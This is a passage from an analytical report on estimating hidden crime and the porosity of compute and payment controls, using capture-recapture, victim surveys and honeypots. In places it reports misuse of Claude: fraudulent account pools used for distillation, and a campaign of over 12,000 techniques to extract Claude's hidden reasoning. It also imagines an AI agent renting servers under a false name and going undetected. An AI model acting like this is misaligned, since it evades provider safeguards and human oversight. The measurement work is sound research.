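| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported region | Several weeks | Use of Claude for the research |
| Russian team building a drone swarm | At most three and a half months | From the start of the project in mid-May to the end of August, when the report's coverage ends |
| Platform serving virologists | Days | Time the operator needed to regain access after a ban |

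An API key is a code that lets a program use a paid service on the key owner's account. Someone who steals a key does not have to pass a sign-up check, because the owner already has. The first two durations therefore show how long stolen access remained useful, but provide little evidence of how well Anthropic screens new customers.

In the drone case, measuring the safeguards' response time from the date of sign-up would overstate it. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, months before the project began, and used eight of the nine only for ordinary freelance work.

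Longer cases also give investigators more to write about, so these durations probably exceed the average for all misuse. The last row matters because a ban achieves less when the operator can quickly replace the account. An operator who repeatedly keeps access for three weeks and then takes three days to regain it has access 88% of the time. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

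### Accounts used to copy Claude's outputs

The September report is more precise about how many accounts some operators held. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. These companies compete with Anthropic, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it also has direct access to the account records. Anthropic gives account numbers for four of them:

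| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days |

These numbers show that well-resourced operators can obtain thousands of accounts despite the sign-up checks. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The proxy services that supply such accounts serve several customers at once. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so adding up the column could count the same account twice.

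The operators also differed widely in how heavily they used each account. If each company spread its traffic evenly, Moonshot sent about six requests per account per day, Zhipu about 280, and Alibaba more than 800 at its peak. An operator may hold thousands of accounts because they are easy to get, or because light use of each one attracts less attention.

The totals also don't show porosity, the share of attempts that succeed. By Little's law, an operator making 500 attempts a day with 10% porosity and an account survival time of 100 days would hold 5,000 live accounts. So would an operator making 5,000 attempts a day with 50% porosity and a survival time of two days. Anthropic would need to publish refused sign-ups and account lifetimes for outsiders to tell which case is closer to the truth.

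Anthropic may already hold some of this information. It says it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. The number of people it asked, and the number who passed but later turned out to be fraudulent, would give a minimum estimate of how often people get past the check.

The report does include a rough success rate for a different kind of barrier. One AI company tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A barrier that blocks most techniques gives limited protection when an attacker can use a successful one thousands of times.

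### Chainalysis's revised totals

Threat reports also change as companies discover old cases. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, publishes a yearly estimate of the money received by addresses it has linked to crime or sanctions. It describes each estimate as a minimum and revises it as it identifies more addresses. The table compares the first estimate for each year with the one the company gave a year later.

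| Year of receipts | First estimate | Estimate a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.0 billion | $18.0 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | 92% |
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
| 2024 | $40.9 billion | About $59 billion | 44% |

The last revised figure is calculated from the company's 2026 report, the latest edition, which put 2025 receipts at $154 billion or more, up 162% from the year before.

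Some revisions have causes other than late discovery. Chainalysis's new total for 2022 included $8.7 billion in claims by creditors of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, added after a court convicted the exchange's founder of fraud. Without those claims, the increase is 50% instead of 92%. Sanctions can also change the totals, because a business's future receipts count as illicit once a government sanctions it. Sanctioned organisations accounted for most of the jump in 2025.

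Even so, the revisions give a rough upper limit on the share of illicit money that Chainalysis had identified at first. Its original estimate for 2023 was 52% of the total it had found a year later, and the true share must be lower if some illicit addresses remain unknown. This share measures how much illicit money Chainalysis detected, not how easily criminals evade payment controls.

The revisions can even reverse a trend. In its 2024 report, Chainalysis compared $24.2 billion for 2023 with a revised $39.6 billion for 2022, an apparent fall of 39%. The 2022 figure included an extra year of discoveries. After another year of discoveries, Chainalysis raised the 2023 figure to $46.1 billion, 16% more than the 2022 figure had been after a year of revisions.

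## Estimating undetected cases from overlapping lists

Chainalysis waited a year, found more addresses, and so learned how much illicit money it had missed. Capture-recapture estimates the missing cases without waiting, using the overlap between separate lists of recorded cases. Researchers first used it to count fish in closed reservoirs. They caught and marked some fish, put them back, and checked how many fish in a second catch had marks. For crime, two organisations' lists of cases replace the two catches.

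### The two-list estimate

Suppose a cloud provider's fraud team lists 200 accounts that criminals opened during a year. A security firm, working separately, lists 150 criminal accounts at the same provider, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The fraud team therefore found 30 of the firm's 150 accounts, or 20%. If the firm's list is a fair sample, the team also found 20% of all the criminal accounts. Since it found 200, the estimated total is 1,000.

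In general, let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of cases on both, and N the unknown total. The first list should contain the same share of the second list as it does of the whole population:

m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

The two lists in the example contain 320 different accounts (200 + 150 − 30), which leaves an estimated 680 on neither.

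The estimate is fragile when the overlap is small. With 20 shared accounts instead of 30, the estimated total rises to 1,500, and with none the formula gives no estimate. According to *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), sparse data and lists that do not overlap are the norm in its field.

### How the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, that the population is closed (no cases enter or leave it between the lists), that the analyst matches cases correctly, and that every case has the same chance of being listed. The table shows what happens when one of the first three assumptions fails. In each row, the true number of criminal accounts at any one time is 1,000, and the lists still contain 200 and 150 accounts.

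| Assumption | How it fails | Accounts on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | The provider tips off the firm about some accounts | 60 | 500 |
| Independent lists | The firm avoids accounts the provider is already investigating | 15 | 2,000 |
| Closed population | New accounts replace half of the old ones before the firm makes its list | 15 | 2,000 |
| Correct matching | The analyst misses a third of the true matches | 20 | 1,500 |
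| Correct matching | The analyst wrongly matches ten pairs of different accounts | 40 | 750 |

Anything that inflates the overlap lowers the estimate, and anything that shrinks the overlap raises it.

The estimate can be too low or too high if some accounts are more likely to be listed than others. Suppose 500 of the accounts belong to careless criminals and have a 40% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 500 belong to careful criminals and have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 250 accounts, and about 85 will be on both, so the estimate will be about 735 instead of 1,000. Now suppose the chances on the second list are swapped, so that the careless criminals' accounts have a 10% chance of appearing on it and the careful criminals' accounts have a 40% chance. Each list will still contain about 250 accounts, but only about 40 will be on both, and the estimate will be about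 1,560.

The formula still works even if only one of the lists gives every account the same chance of appearing on it. A provider could therefore greatly improve its estimate by investigating a random sample of its customers and using the criminals it finds as the second list. This would work even if its ordinary fraud detection caught only careless criminals, as long as the investigators could recognise careful ones.

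### The assumption that no data can test

Adolphe Quetelet, to whom criminologists trace the idea of the dark figure, also promoted this method as a cheaper way to take a census. He gave it up after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) describe nearly two centuries of similar disputes since then over whether the assumptions hold.

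The example above shows why more data of the same kind cannot establish whether the lists are independent. The provider alone listed 170 accounts, the firm alone listed 120, and both listed 30. If the lists are independent, the number on neither is 170 × 120 / 30, or 680, and the total is 1,000. If being on one list doubles an account's odds of being on the other, the number on neither doubles to 1,360 and the total is 1,680. If being on one list halves those odds, the number on neither falls to 340 and the total is 660. All three assumptions fit the observed counts exactly.

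With a third list, analysts can estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked. This requires another assumption, usually that the link between any two lists is the same among cases on the third list as among cases missing from it. Nobody can check that assumption, because doing so would require knowing how many cases are on no list.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of assumption. They used four lists that together named 4,400 civilian casualties of the 1999 Kosovo war. When they assumed that two of the lists were independent, they estimated 9,691 casualties (95% confidence interval 8,074 to 11,308). With the standard assumption for four lists, the same data gave 16,941, far outside that interval. The interval accounts only for random variation,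 not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. They conclude that researchers who cannot justify any particular assumption should not publish an estimate.

The problem also occurs in wildlife studies. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) discusses a classic study in which researchers trapped 68 snowshoe hares over six occasions. Models that fit the data about equally well gave estimates of the total from 76 to 92.

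### Ransomware attacks in the Netherlands

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied capture-recapture to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022, using three lists:

- 434 attacks that companies had reported to the police;
- 69 attacks handled by the country's leading incident response firm, which helps victims recover;
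- 61 attacks from leak sites, where ransomware groups publish data stolen from victims who have not paid.

The researchers matched the lists by company name, company size and date, which left 477 different attacks. They then compared six statistical models that differed in the links they allowed between the lists and company size. The first three columns of figures below come from the model they chose.

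| Company size | On at least one list | Estimated unseen (95% interval) | Estimated total | Unseen, across all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more employees) | 57 | 81 (55 to 123) | 138 | 72 to 169 |
| Medium (51 to 250) | 88 | 131 (98 to 190) | 219 | 111 to 274 |
| Small (1 to 50) | 332 | 2,373 (1,273 to 7,057) | 2,705 | 751 to 11,978 |

Meurs and colleagues regard their estimates for large and medium companies as reliable, but not the one for small companies. The range across models supports their caution about small companies but also gives some reason to doubt the other two estimates. The highest figures all come from a model that allows a direct link between appearing on the police list and appearing on a leak site. Such a link is plausible because a company whose stolen data is already public has less to lose by going to the police. The model with this link scored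 better on one common measure of fit, and the model the researchers chose scored better on another. Allowing for the link roughly doubles the estimate of unseen attacks on large companies, from 81 to 169, which is well outside the published interval.

The researchers set that model aside because they concluded that sparse data on small companies had made all of its estimates unstable. When they refitted it without the small companies, it gave 81 unseen attacks for large companies and 130 for medium ones, almost the same as their preferred model. This makes the lower figures more likely, but they still depend on an untestable assumption about attacks that appear on none of the three lists.

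The three lists together include 41.4% of attacks on large companies (57 of 138) and 40.2% of those on medium companies (88 of 219). The paper's abstract incorrectly gives these as the shares that "were reported to the police", which must be lower. The abstract also gives 2,373 attacks for small companies alongside the totals for the other two groups, but 2,373 includes only the unseen attacks. The printed table of overlaps implies lists of 426, 55 and 63 attacks, which do not match the sizes given in the text.

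Even so, all six models estimated that the three lists together contained between 25% and 44% of ransomware attacks on large companies. That means there were between one and three unrecorded attacks for every recorded one. A Dutch business survey that the researchers used as a check gave somewhat higher yearly rates.

Ransomware also suits the method unusually well, because the victim nearly always knows about the attack and companies' registered names make them fairly easy to match across lists. Criminals who rent servers under false names are much harder to match. If one person appears under different names on two lists, the analyst will miss the overlap and overestimate the number of criminals.

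### Estimates from repeat arrests

Analysts can also work from a single list if it shows how often the police caught each person. Many repeat arrests suggest that the police have caught most of the offenders, but if almost everyone on the list appears only once, there are probably many more to find.

Suppose there are N offenders and the police arrest each of them at random, λ times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes random events of this kind, the expected numbers arrested zero times, once and twice are:

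f0 = N × e^(−λ)

f1 = N × λ × e^(−λ)

f2 = N × (λ² / 2) × e^(−λ)

Squaring f1 and dividing by 2 × f2 cancels λ² and leaves N × e^(−λ), which is f0. An analyst can therefore estimate the number never caught from two numbers in the file:

f0 = f1² / (2 × f2)

If the police caught 400 people once and 40 people twice, the estimated number of people never caught is 400² / (2 × 40), or 2,000. *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) explains that the statistician Anne Chao proposed this formula as a lower bound, so 2,000 is a minimum. The formula gives too low a number when some offenders are easier to catch than others, because those who are easier to catch account for most of the repeat arrests.

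The true number can be far above the bound. If this example also included 10,000 very careful offenders, each with a one in 1,000 chance of arrest, about ten of them would be arrested, almost certainly only once each. The estimate of people never caught would rise from 2,000 to about 2,100, although the true number would rise by about 9,990. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that Chao's bound severely underestimates populations this mixed.

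The lower bound can also be too high, because it assumes that one arrest does not change the chance of another. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2024), in *singleRcapture*, point out that people imprisoned after a first arrest may have no opportunity for a second. Suppose prison prevented 40 of the 400 people caught once from being arrested again. Without prison, the file would have shown 360 people caught once and 80 caught twice, and the estimate would have been 810 instead of 2,000.

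Account bans create a similar problem online, because someone who returns under another name looks like a second person caught once. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts counted each account as one actor, so f2 is zero and the formula gives no estimate. A provider that linked accounts through shared payment details or devices could at least attempt the calculation.

*A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, 2007) uses a related method, devised by the statistician Daniel Zelterman, to estimate the number of marijuana growers in Quebec from arrests between 1998 and 2002. The method first estimates the average number of arrests per person as λ = 2 × f2 / f1. It then divides the number of people arrested by the chance of being arrested at least once, 1 − e^(−λ). In the example where f1 is 400 and f2 is 40, λ is 0.2 and the chance of at least one arrest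 is 18%, which gives a total of about 2,430 offenders, compared with 2,440 from Chao's method.

Bouchard estimated that about 45,000 growers in Quebec were at risk of arrest in 2002. Bouchard also made separate estimates for different kinds of grower and found that those who ran large, sophisticated hydroponic sites (which grow plants in liquid instead of soil) faced a lower risk of arrest than those with smaller operations. Because of this detection bias, arrest records alone would understate the share of growers at the larger sites.

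### Modelling crime and reporting as two hidden events

The Swiss working paper by Bellert and colleagues estimated that more than 99% of cybercrime against companies never reaches the police. It uses a different method, treating each recorded case as the result of two hidden events: a company suffers an incident, and the company reports it. The chance of a record is the chance of an incident multiplied by the chance that the company reports it.

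Police records show only the product of the rate at which companies suffer incidents and the rate at which they report them. A monthly record rate of 0.03% could mean that 3% of companies suffer an incident and 1% of those report it, or that 0.3% suffer one and 10% report it. To separate the two rates, the researchers looked for variables that should affect only one of them. For incidents, they used the Covid home-working period and whether a company was a retailer or an online shop. For reporting, they used factors such as a company's legal form, whether it was listed on the stock exchange, and whether new data-protection rules were in force. The model also accounts for whether the company had reported anything in the previous year.

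Good variables of this kind can show how incident rates differ between companies, but they can't alone show how common incidents are. Suppose 0.04% of retailers and 0.02% of other companies appear in the file each month, and both groups report incidents at the same rate. Retailers then have incidents twice as often, but the true monthly rates could be 20% and 10%, with one incident in 500 reported, or 2% and 1%, with one in 50 reported. The model distinguishes between such possibilities by assuming that the probability of an incident and the probability of reporting it each follow a particular mathematical curve. If the real relationship has a different shape, the estimate could be far off even with perfect variables.

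In the paper's test on a million simulated cases, the method estimated a crime rate of 72.7%, against a true rate of 72.1%. This test was much easier than the Swiss data because the simulation used the same curve that the model assumes, and about 60% of the simulated subjects had a recorded crime, compared with 0.03% of companies a month in St. Gallen.

The Swiss results also depend heavily on which variables the model includes. With the variables listed above, the estimated monthly rate is 17.9% in St. Gallen and 9.8% in Zug. Adding company size lowers the estimates to 10.8% and 2.4%. (The ranges in the paper's introduction mistakenly give 9.8% for St. Gallen and 10.8% for Zug.) If each month were independent, a monthly rate of 17.9% would mean that 91% of companies in St. Gallen suffer an incident in a given year, and a rate of 2.4% would mean that about 25% of companies in Zug do.

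One of the reporting variables, whether a company has its registered office in another canton, looks especially doubtful. Half of the companies that reported incidents in St. Gallen were registered in another canton, but the data include such companies only if they reported something, so the variable partly measures the outcome it is meant to help explain.

The paper also tests whether the variables meant to affect only incidents or only reporting in fact affect both. A score above 6.63 is a warning sign that they do, and the Swiss models scored between 31 and 145. Bellert and colleagues advise caution. Low reporting rates in other research already suggested that police files miss most cybercrime against companies, and these results make that likely, but the specific percentages deserve little weight.

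### Whether such estimates are worth making

Some criminologists think researchers shouldn't attempt estimates like these. Ferwerda (2023) sets out their case in *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?*, using money laundering as the example. The most influential critic, Peter Reuter, argues that knowing the total amount laundered "serves no important policy purpose". The controls exist to reduce the crimes behind the money, such as drug dealing and terrorism, and agencies judged on the volume of laundering would go after the easiest cases. Reuter also sees no method that could produce a credible number. Some estimates have relied on a survey of fraud experts to which only 10% replied. Another critic, Kruisbergen, adds that limited public research money could do more good elsewhere.

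Ferwerda accepts many of these criticisms of current estimates, which may show whether laundering in a country amounts to millions or billions but are too rough to test whether a policy works. He still thinks researchers should keep trying, because governments need to know the size of a problem to set priorities and to find out whether their policies reduce it. He compares the field to unemployment statistics, which researchers began developing in 1880 but which gained wide acceptance only in the late 1930s.

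The comparison with unemployment is a little too hopeful. Statisticians can ask a random sample of people whether they have a job, and most will answer truthfully, but this doesn't work with money launderers. Still, rough estimates sometimes influence policy. British officials knew of 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, and a capture-recapture study put the true number between 10,000 and 13,000. That estimate formed part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act of 2015, although other researchers later disputed whether the method was sound.

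Binette and Steorts recommend testing the method on a group whose size is already known, such as all the cases on one list, to see whether the other lists give the right total. A method that fails this test is probably unreliable, but one that passes could still be wrong about cases on no list, since every case in the test is on at least one.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of three could still be useful for assessing compute and payment controls. It would distinguish a provider that catches about half of its criminal customers from one that catches one in 100, but would be too imprecise to show whether a new identity check had reduced the number of criminal customers by 20%.

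### Offenders whom no list can catch

All of these methods extrapolate from people who had some chance of being recorded. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz call the result an estimate of the *observable* population, because the data contain no information about anyone who had no chance of being recorded. Suppose the first example had another 5,000 criminal accounts that neither the provider nor the security firm could detect. They would add nothing to n1, n2 or m, so the estimate would still be 1,000.

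Adding lists helps only if the new ones can include people the existing ones would miss. Police reports, abuse complaints and incident response records all start with someone noticing harm. An AI agent that rented a server under a false name, paid its bills and attacked nobody would probably be missing from all three, however many years of data an analyst combined. A random audit of customers might find such an agent.

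### Why hidden offences are still not porosity

Even a perfect capture-recapture estimate gives only C + U. Calculating porosity also requires B, the number of attempts that the chokepoint blocked.

A cloud provider is well placed to combine the two because it records its own refusals. It would first have to exclude honest customers it had refused by mistake, then count both parts in the same unit, since 9,000 refused applications might come from 300 people who were each refused 30 times. If all 300 eventually opened an account, the provider would have kept none of them out, even though it blocked most of their applications.

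The ransomware estimates are a less direct measure of how easily controls are evaded because they count victims. The 138 attacks on large Dutch companies could have come from ten groups or from 100, and a group can use one rented server against many victims. No list in the study recorded how many servers the attackers tried to rent or how many providers refused them.

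## Surveys of victims

Capture-recapture starts from recorded offences, whereas in a victimisation survey interviewers ask a random sample of the public whether they have been victims of certain crimes. Statisticians then scale the answers up to the whole population, including victims who never told the police. If interviewers question 10,000 people in a country of 50 million, each respondent represents 5,000 people, so 780 victims in the sample give an estimate of 3.9 million nationally.

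Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit homes and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the results. The edition for the year to June 2026 covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, because people interviewed at the start of that year described the 12 months before their interviews.

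Kemp, Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) suggest in *The Dark Figure and the Cyber Fraud Rise in Europe* that victims may not report a fraud to the police for reasons such as embarrassment, not knowing where to report it, or already having a refund from their bank. They may still tell an interviewer about it, especially if the questions are tactful. A US survey in 2017 avoided the word "fraud", did not call anyone a victim, and accepted answers from people who could not prove an intent to deceive them (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*).

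### How many victims tell the police

Older studies of online fraud commonly estimate that 11% to 14% of victims tell the police. Official surveys suggest this range is still about right for fraud in England and Wales, but too high for hacking there and for identity theft in the United States.

| Country | Crime | Estimated number | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Fraud | 4.5 million incidents, year to June 2026 | 1 in 8 |
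| England and Wales | Computer misuse (hacking and viruses) | 817,000 incidents, year to June 2026 | About 1 in 25 |
| United States | Identity theft | 23.9 million people, 2021 | 7% |
| Netherlands | Ransomware against companies | No current official count | 18% |

The English reporting rates, from a bulletin ONS published in July 2025, are slightly older than the counts beside them. They include reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. The US figures are from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). Neither country's figures separate online offences from the rest, so they can include phone scams and stolen wallets.

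Among US victims of identity theft, 67% told a bank or card company and 7% told the police. In England and Wales, according to ONS, victims got all their money back in 85% of the bank and credit account frauds that caused a loss, which leaves them little reason to call the police as well. Banks' own files therefore probably record a much larger share of payment fraud than police files do.

Police figures can also move in the opposite direction from the survey. In the year to March 2025, the survey estimate for computer misuse fell by 32%, to 692,000 incidents, while reports to Action Fraud rose by 36%, to 55,576. Reports rose from 4% to 8% of estimated incidents. An analyst with only the reports would have concluded that hacking was growing fast.

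That 8% is also twice the share of victims who told interviewers they had reported the crime. One likely reason is that police reports include crimes against businesses, which a household survey misses (Office for Statistics Regulation, *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*). Dividing police reports by a survey estimate can therefore give a misleading reporting rate even when both numbers are accurate.

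Administrative changes can also have a large effect on the number of reports. Fraud reports from UK Finance, which represents banks, rose by 79% to about a million in the year to June 2026, while the survey estimate for fraud rose by 11%. ONS attributes the rise in reports mainly to closer contact with UK Finance's members.

### What US crime statistics leave out

The United States has no regular national survey of cybercrime as a whole. The Better Cybercrime Metrics Act required BJS to add cybercrime to its national victim survey and the FBI to add it to police statistics. Westat's *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements* (2026), which BJS published in May, was still examining which cybercrimes a survey could feasibly cover.

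The same law led to an expert panel's review, published as the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). The panel found that police had few ways to mark an offence as cybercrime in the FBI's incident-based system. Only two offence codes, identity theft and hacking, were added specifically to cover cybercrime better. For other offences, officers can give the location as "cyberspace" or tick "computer equipment" in a field that also covers drugs and alcohol. The current manual's only examples of computer equipment concern drivers distracted by their phones.

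Officers use both markers inconsistently. In the 2022 data, they gave cyberspace as the location of 32 rapes and 72 simple assaults, although the FBI's rules do not allow this. For hacking, where both markers would usually make sense, they chose cyberspace 1,714 times and computer equipment 1,921 times, but both together only 823 times. About a third of police agencies, including those of New York and Los Angeles, sent no data to the system in 2021 and 2022.

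Stern (2025), who chaired the panel, gives ransomware as another example in *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*. Police can record an attack as extortion and add both markers, but this does not seem to be common. It is also unclear whether to count a data breach that affects a million customers as one crime or a million. The panel recommended a compulsory field in every crime report for how far the offence involved computers.

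That field would help analysts find cybercrimes that police already record, but it would not identify evasion of compute controls. The system has no code for renting a server under a false name. An officer would probably file such a case under impersonation or wire fraud, which also cover offences unrelated to servers.

### Dutch companies

Statistics Netherlands surveys companies for its Cybersecurity Monitor. Its *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient* gives the share of companies affected by an outside attack, such as an IT failure caused by ransomware. Its table combines incidents that cost the company money with those that did not.

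| Employees | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 to 49 | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| 50 to 249 | 29% | 10% | 8% |
| 250 or more | 39% | 16% | 16% |

Large companies report incidents about five times as often as the smallest ones, even though they take many more precautions. They have more staff and systems to attack, and may be more attractive targets. They are probably also better at noticing attacks, so the real difference is probably smaller than the reported one.

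These rates cover all external attacks, so they are not directly comparable with estimates for ransomware alone. The monitor's 2023 edition included questions about ransomware. Of the companies hit by ransomware, 37% had hired a security firm and 18% had gone to the police, which smaller companies were less likely to do, according to *Cybersecuritymonitor 2023*, a summary in the trade magazine Security Management.

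The main alternative to the survey is counting attacks in the records of police and security firms. *Ransomware Jaarbeeld 2025*, from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), estimates that these records include about 40% of attacks on organisations with roughly 50 or more staff, but only 10% to 15% of those on smaller ones. This agrees with the survey's finding that small companies are less likely to go to the police.

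The NCSC's coverage figures closely match those implied by Meurs and colleagues' capture-recapture study, so they probably don't support it independently. The range for small organisations also looks too narrow, because coverage estimates from the study's six models range from 3% to 31%.

In the NCSC's data, 33% of victims filed a police report, compared with 18% in the survey. But the NCSC can count only attacks it knows about, and it learns of some from the police. If its data include every attack reported to the police but only 40% of all attacks, the true reporting rate is 33% × 40%, or 13%. If they include only 10% to 15% of all attacks, which is the coverage the NCSC gives for small organisations, the rate is 3% to 5%.

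The survey's 18% is higher than any of these. Some companies may have called the police without filing a formal report, or used the term ransomware for incidents that the NCSC's experts would have excluded. The two figures also cover different years.

The survey cannot establish how many attacks there were. In April 2025, Statistics Netherlands removed the absolute number of ransomware attacks from *Cybersecuritymonitor 2023* because it had concluded that the ransomware figures could be improved.

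### How one answer can add $10 billion

Surveys are much less reliable for estimating the cost of cybercrime than for counting its victims. Florêncio and Herley (2011) concluded in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the loss surveys they examined.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people and scale the results up to a population of 200 million. Each respondent then stands for 200,000 people. If one of them falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the national estimate rises by:

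$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

Understated losses are unlikely to cancel out exaggerated ones, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but there is no limit to how much anyone can exaggerate.

A 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission reached 4,917 people. The researchers discarded two respondents' answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses of $15.6 billion, bringing the total to about $53 billion, close to the Commission's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. The apparent dip in 2006 may therefore be due more to how the researchers treated outliers than to any change in crime.

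Loss estimates can be badly wrong even if everyone tells the truth, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 will include about 20. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses are as unequal as American wealth, one of those 20 will account for about half the total. The estimate then depends heavily on whether the sample includes someone with a very large loss.

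Publishing losses in bands can limit how much one false answer distorts the results. For the year to March 2025, ONS reported that 70% of frauds with a loss cost the victim less than £250, 19% cost £250 to £999, and 11% cost £1,000 or more, including 1% that cost at least £10,000. A respondent who invented a £10 million loss would add only one case to the top band. BJS, however, still published a total for identity theft losses in 2021, $16.4 billion.

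### Why yes-or-no answers are safer

A false claim distorts an estimate of the victimisation rate far less than an estimate of losses. In the survey of 1,000 people, one false claim raises the estimated rate by 0.1 percentage points, whether the claimed loss is $50 or $50 million.

Even a small share of false claims can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of a rare crime. According to the ONS, 7.8% of people in England and Wales were victims of fraud in the year to March 2026. If that were the true rate and 1% of non-victims wrongly said they were victims, the survey estimate would be 8.7%. For a crime that affects 0.2% of people, the same error would produce an estimate of 1.2%, six times the true rate.

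Florêncio and Herley also warn that victims may be more likely than other people to respond. For a rare crime, if victims are five times as likely to take part, the estimated rate will be about five times too high. High response rates limit this problem. NIJ's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* reports that 77% of eligible people took part in the 2017 US fraud survey, and BJS estimated that 1.25% of adults had been victims. Even if people who did not respond had been victims at twice that rate, the true rate would have been only about 1.5%.

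The choice of questions can make a much larger difference. BJS had expected that survey to find that about 12% of adults were victims, roughly ten times what it found. Langton and colleagues compared it with 14 other sources, whose rates ranged from under 0.1% to 21%. Some of those sources counted identity theft or failed attempts as fraud, which the BJS survey did not. The BJS questions may also have been so specific that some victims answered no. Langton and colleagues could not determine how much each factor contributed.

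Changes over time within one survey are therefore usually more reliable than comparisons between surveys, as long as the questions stay the same. The English survey has covered fraud and computer misuse since the year to March 2017. Over that period, its estimate for fraud rose by 34% and its estimate for computer misuse fell by 54%.

### Crimes with no victim to interview

People can tell an interviewer only about crimes they noticed, and Kemp and colleagues point out that fraud victims who don't check their bank accounts may never find out. The English survey also excludes offences with no individual victim and crimes against companies.

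Many of the offences that compute and payment controls are meant to stop fall into this gap. Suppose criminals open 10,000 server accounts under false names. They pay for 4,000 with cards stolen from 4,000 different people, and for the rest with their own cryptocurrency. If 3,000 of the cardholders notice, even a survey of the entire population would find only those 3,000 cases, and they would look like ordinary card fraud. The 6,000 accounts bought with cryptocurrency have no cardholder to interview. Laundering drug money through a bank also leaves no account holder with a loss to report.

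If false claims are rare, a survey gives a minimum number of successful crimes of the kind it asks about. It does not give porosity, the share of attempts that succeed, because the public never sees most of the attempts that a bank or cloud provider blocks. In the year to March 2025, about 3 million (71%) of the estimated 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales led to a loss. The 4.2 million includes only incidents that victims knew about, so the 71% is not a success rate for all attempts.

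A survey of the companies that run the chokepoints would fill part of the gap. They could report how many applications they refused, but not how many false customers they missed.

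## Honeypots and network sensors

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers set up to attract attacks. It logs attacks as they arrive, so unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on victims noticing them.

### How a decoy records an attack

Honeypots can record some denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In a "reflection" attack, the attacker sends small requests to many badly configured servers and forges the target's address as the return address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the target. A honeypot poses as one of these servers and logs the requests it receives. The log shows whom the attacker was trying to hit, when and for how long, but not where the attacker was.

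Attackers also send requests just to find or test servers, so researchers have to decide what counts as an attack. Hopscotch, a honeypot run by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, requires at least five packets aimed at the same target and treats the attack as over after 15 minutes without further packets. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study which found that different honeypots' definitions changed the set of targets by 15% to 45%.

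Honeypots of this kind miss attacks that go straight to the target. A network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses, detects some of these. If the attacker forges random return addresses, the target replies to those addresses, and some replies reach the telescope. Neither method records direct attacks that use real return addresses.

### Estimating coverage by adding sensors

Researchers can judge how much a set of decoys misses by adding decoys one at a time and counting the new attacks each one finds. This invented example has 1,000 attacks, each with a 20% chance of using any given decoy.

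| Decoys | Attacks seen by at least one | New attacks found by the last decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 360 | 160 |
| 5 | 672 | 82 |
| 10 | 893 | 27 |
| 20 | 988 | 3 |

The total number of recorded attacks has almost stopped growing by the twentieth decoy, which suggests that the set is nearly complete. But as with capture-recapture, this applies only to attacks that the decoys had some chance of recording.

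Hiesgen and colleagues' data allow a small version of this test with two real honeypots, Hopscotch, which uses 65 internet addresses, and AmpPot, which answers from about 30. The researchers counted 28.5 million targets from 2019 to mid-2023 across these honeypots and two network telescopes, counting an address again if it was attacked on another day. Each honeypot saw about 48% of the targets, and together they saw 69%. A single honeypot therefore missed many targets, and adding the second raised the number seen by more than 40%.

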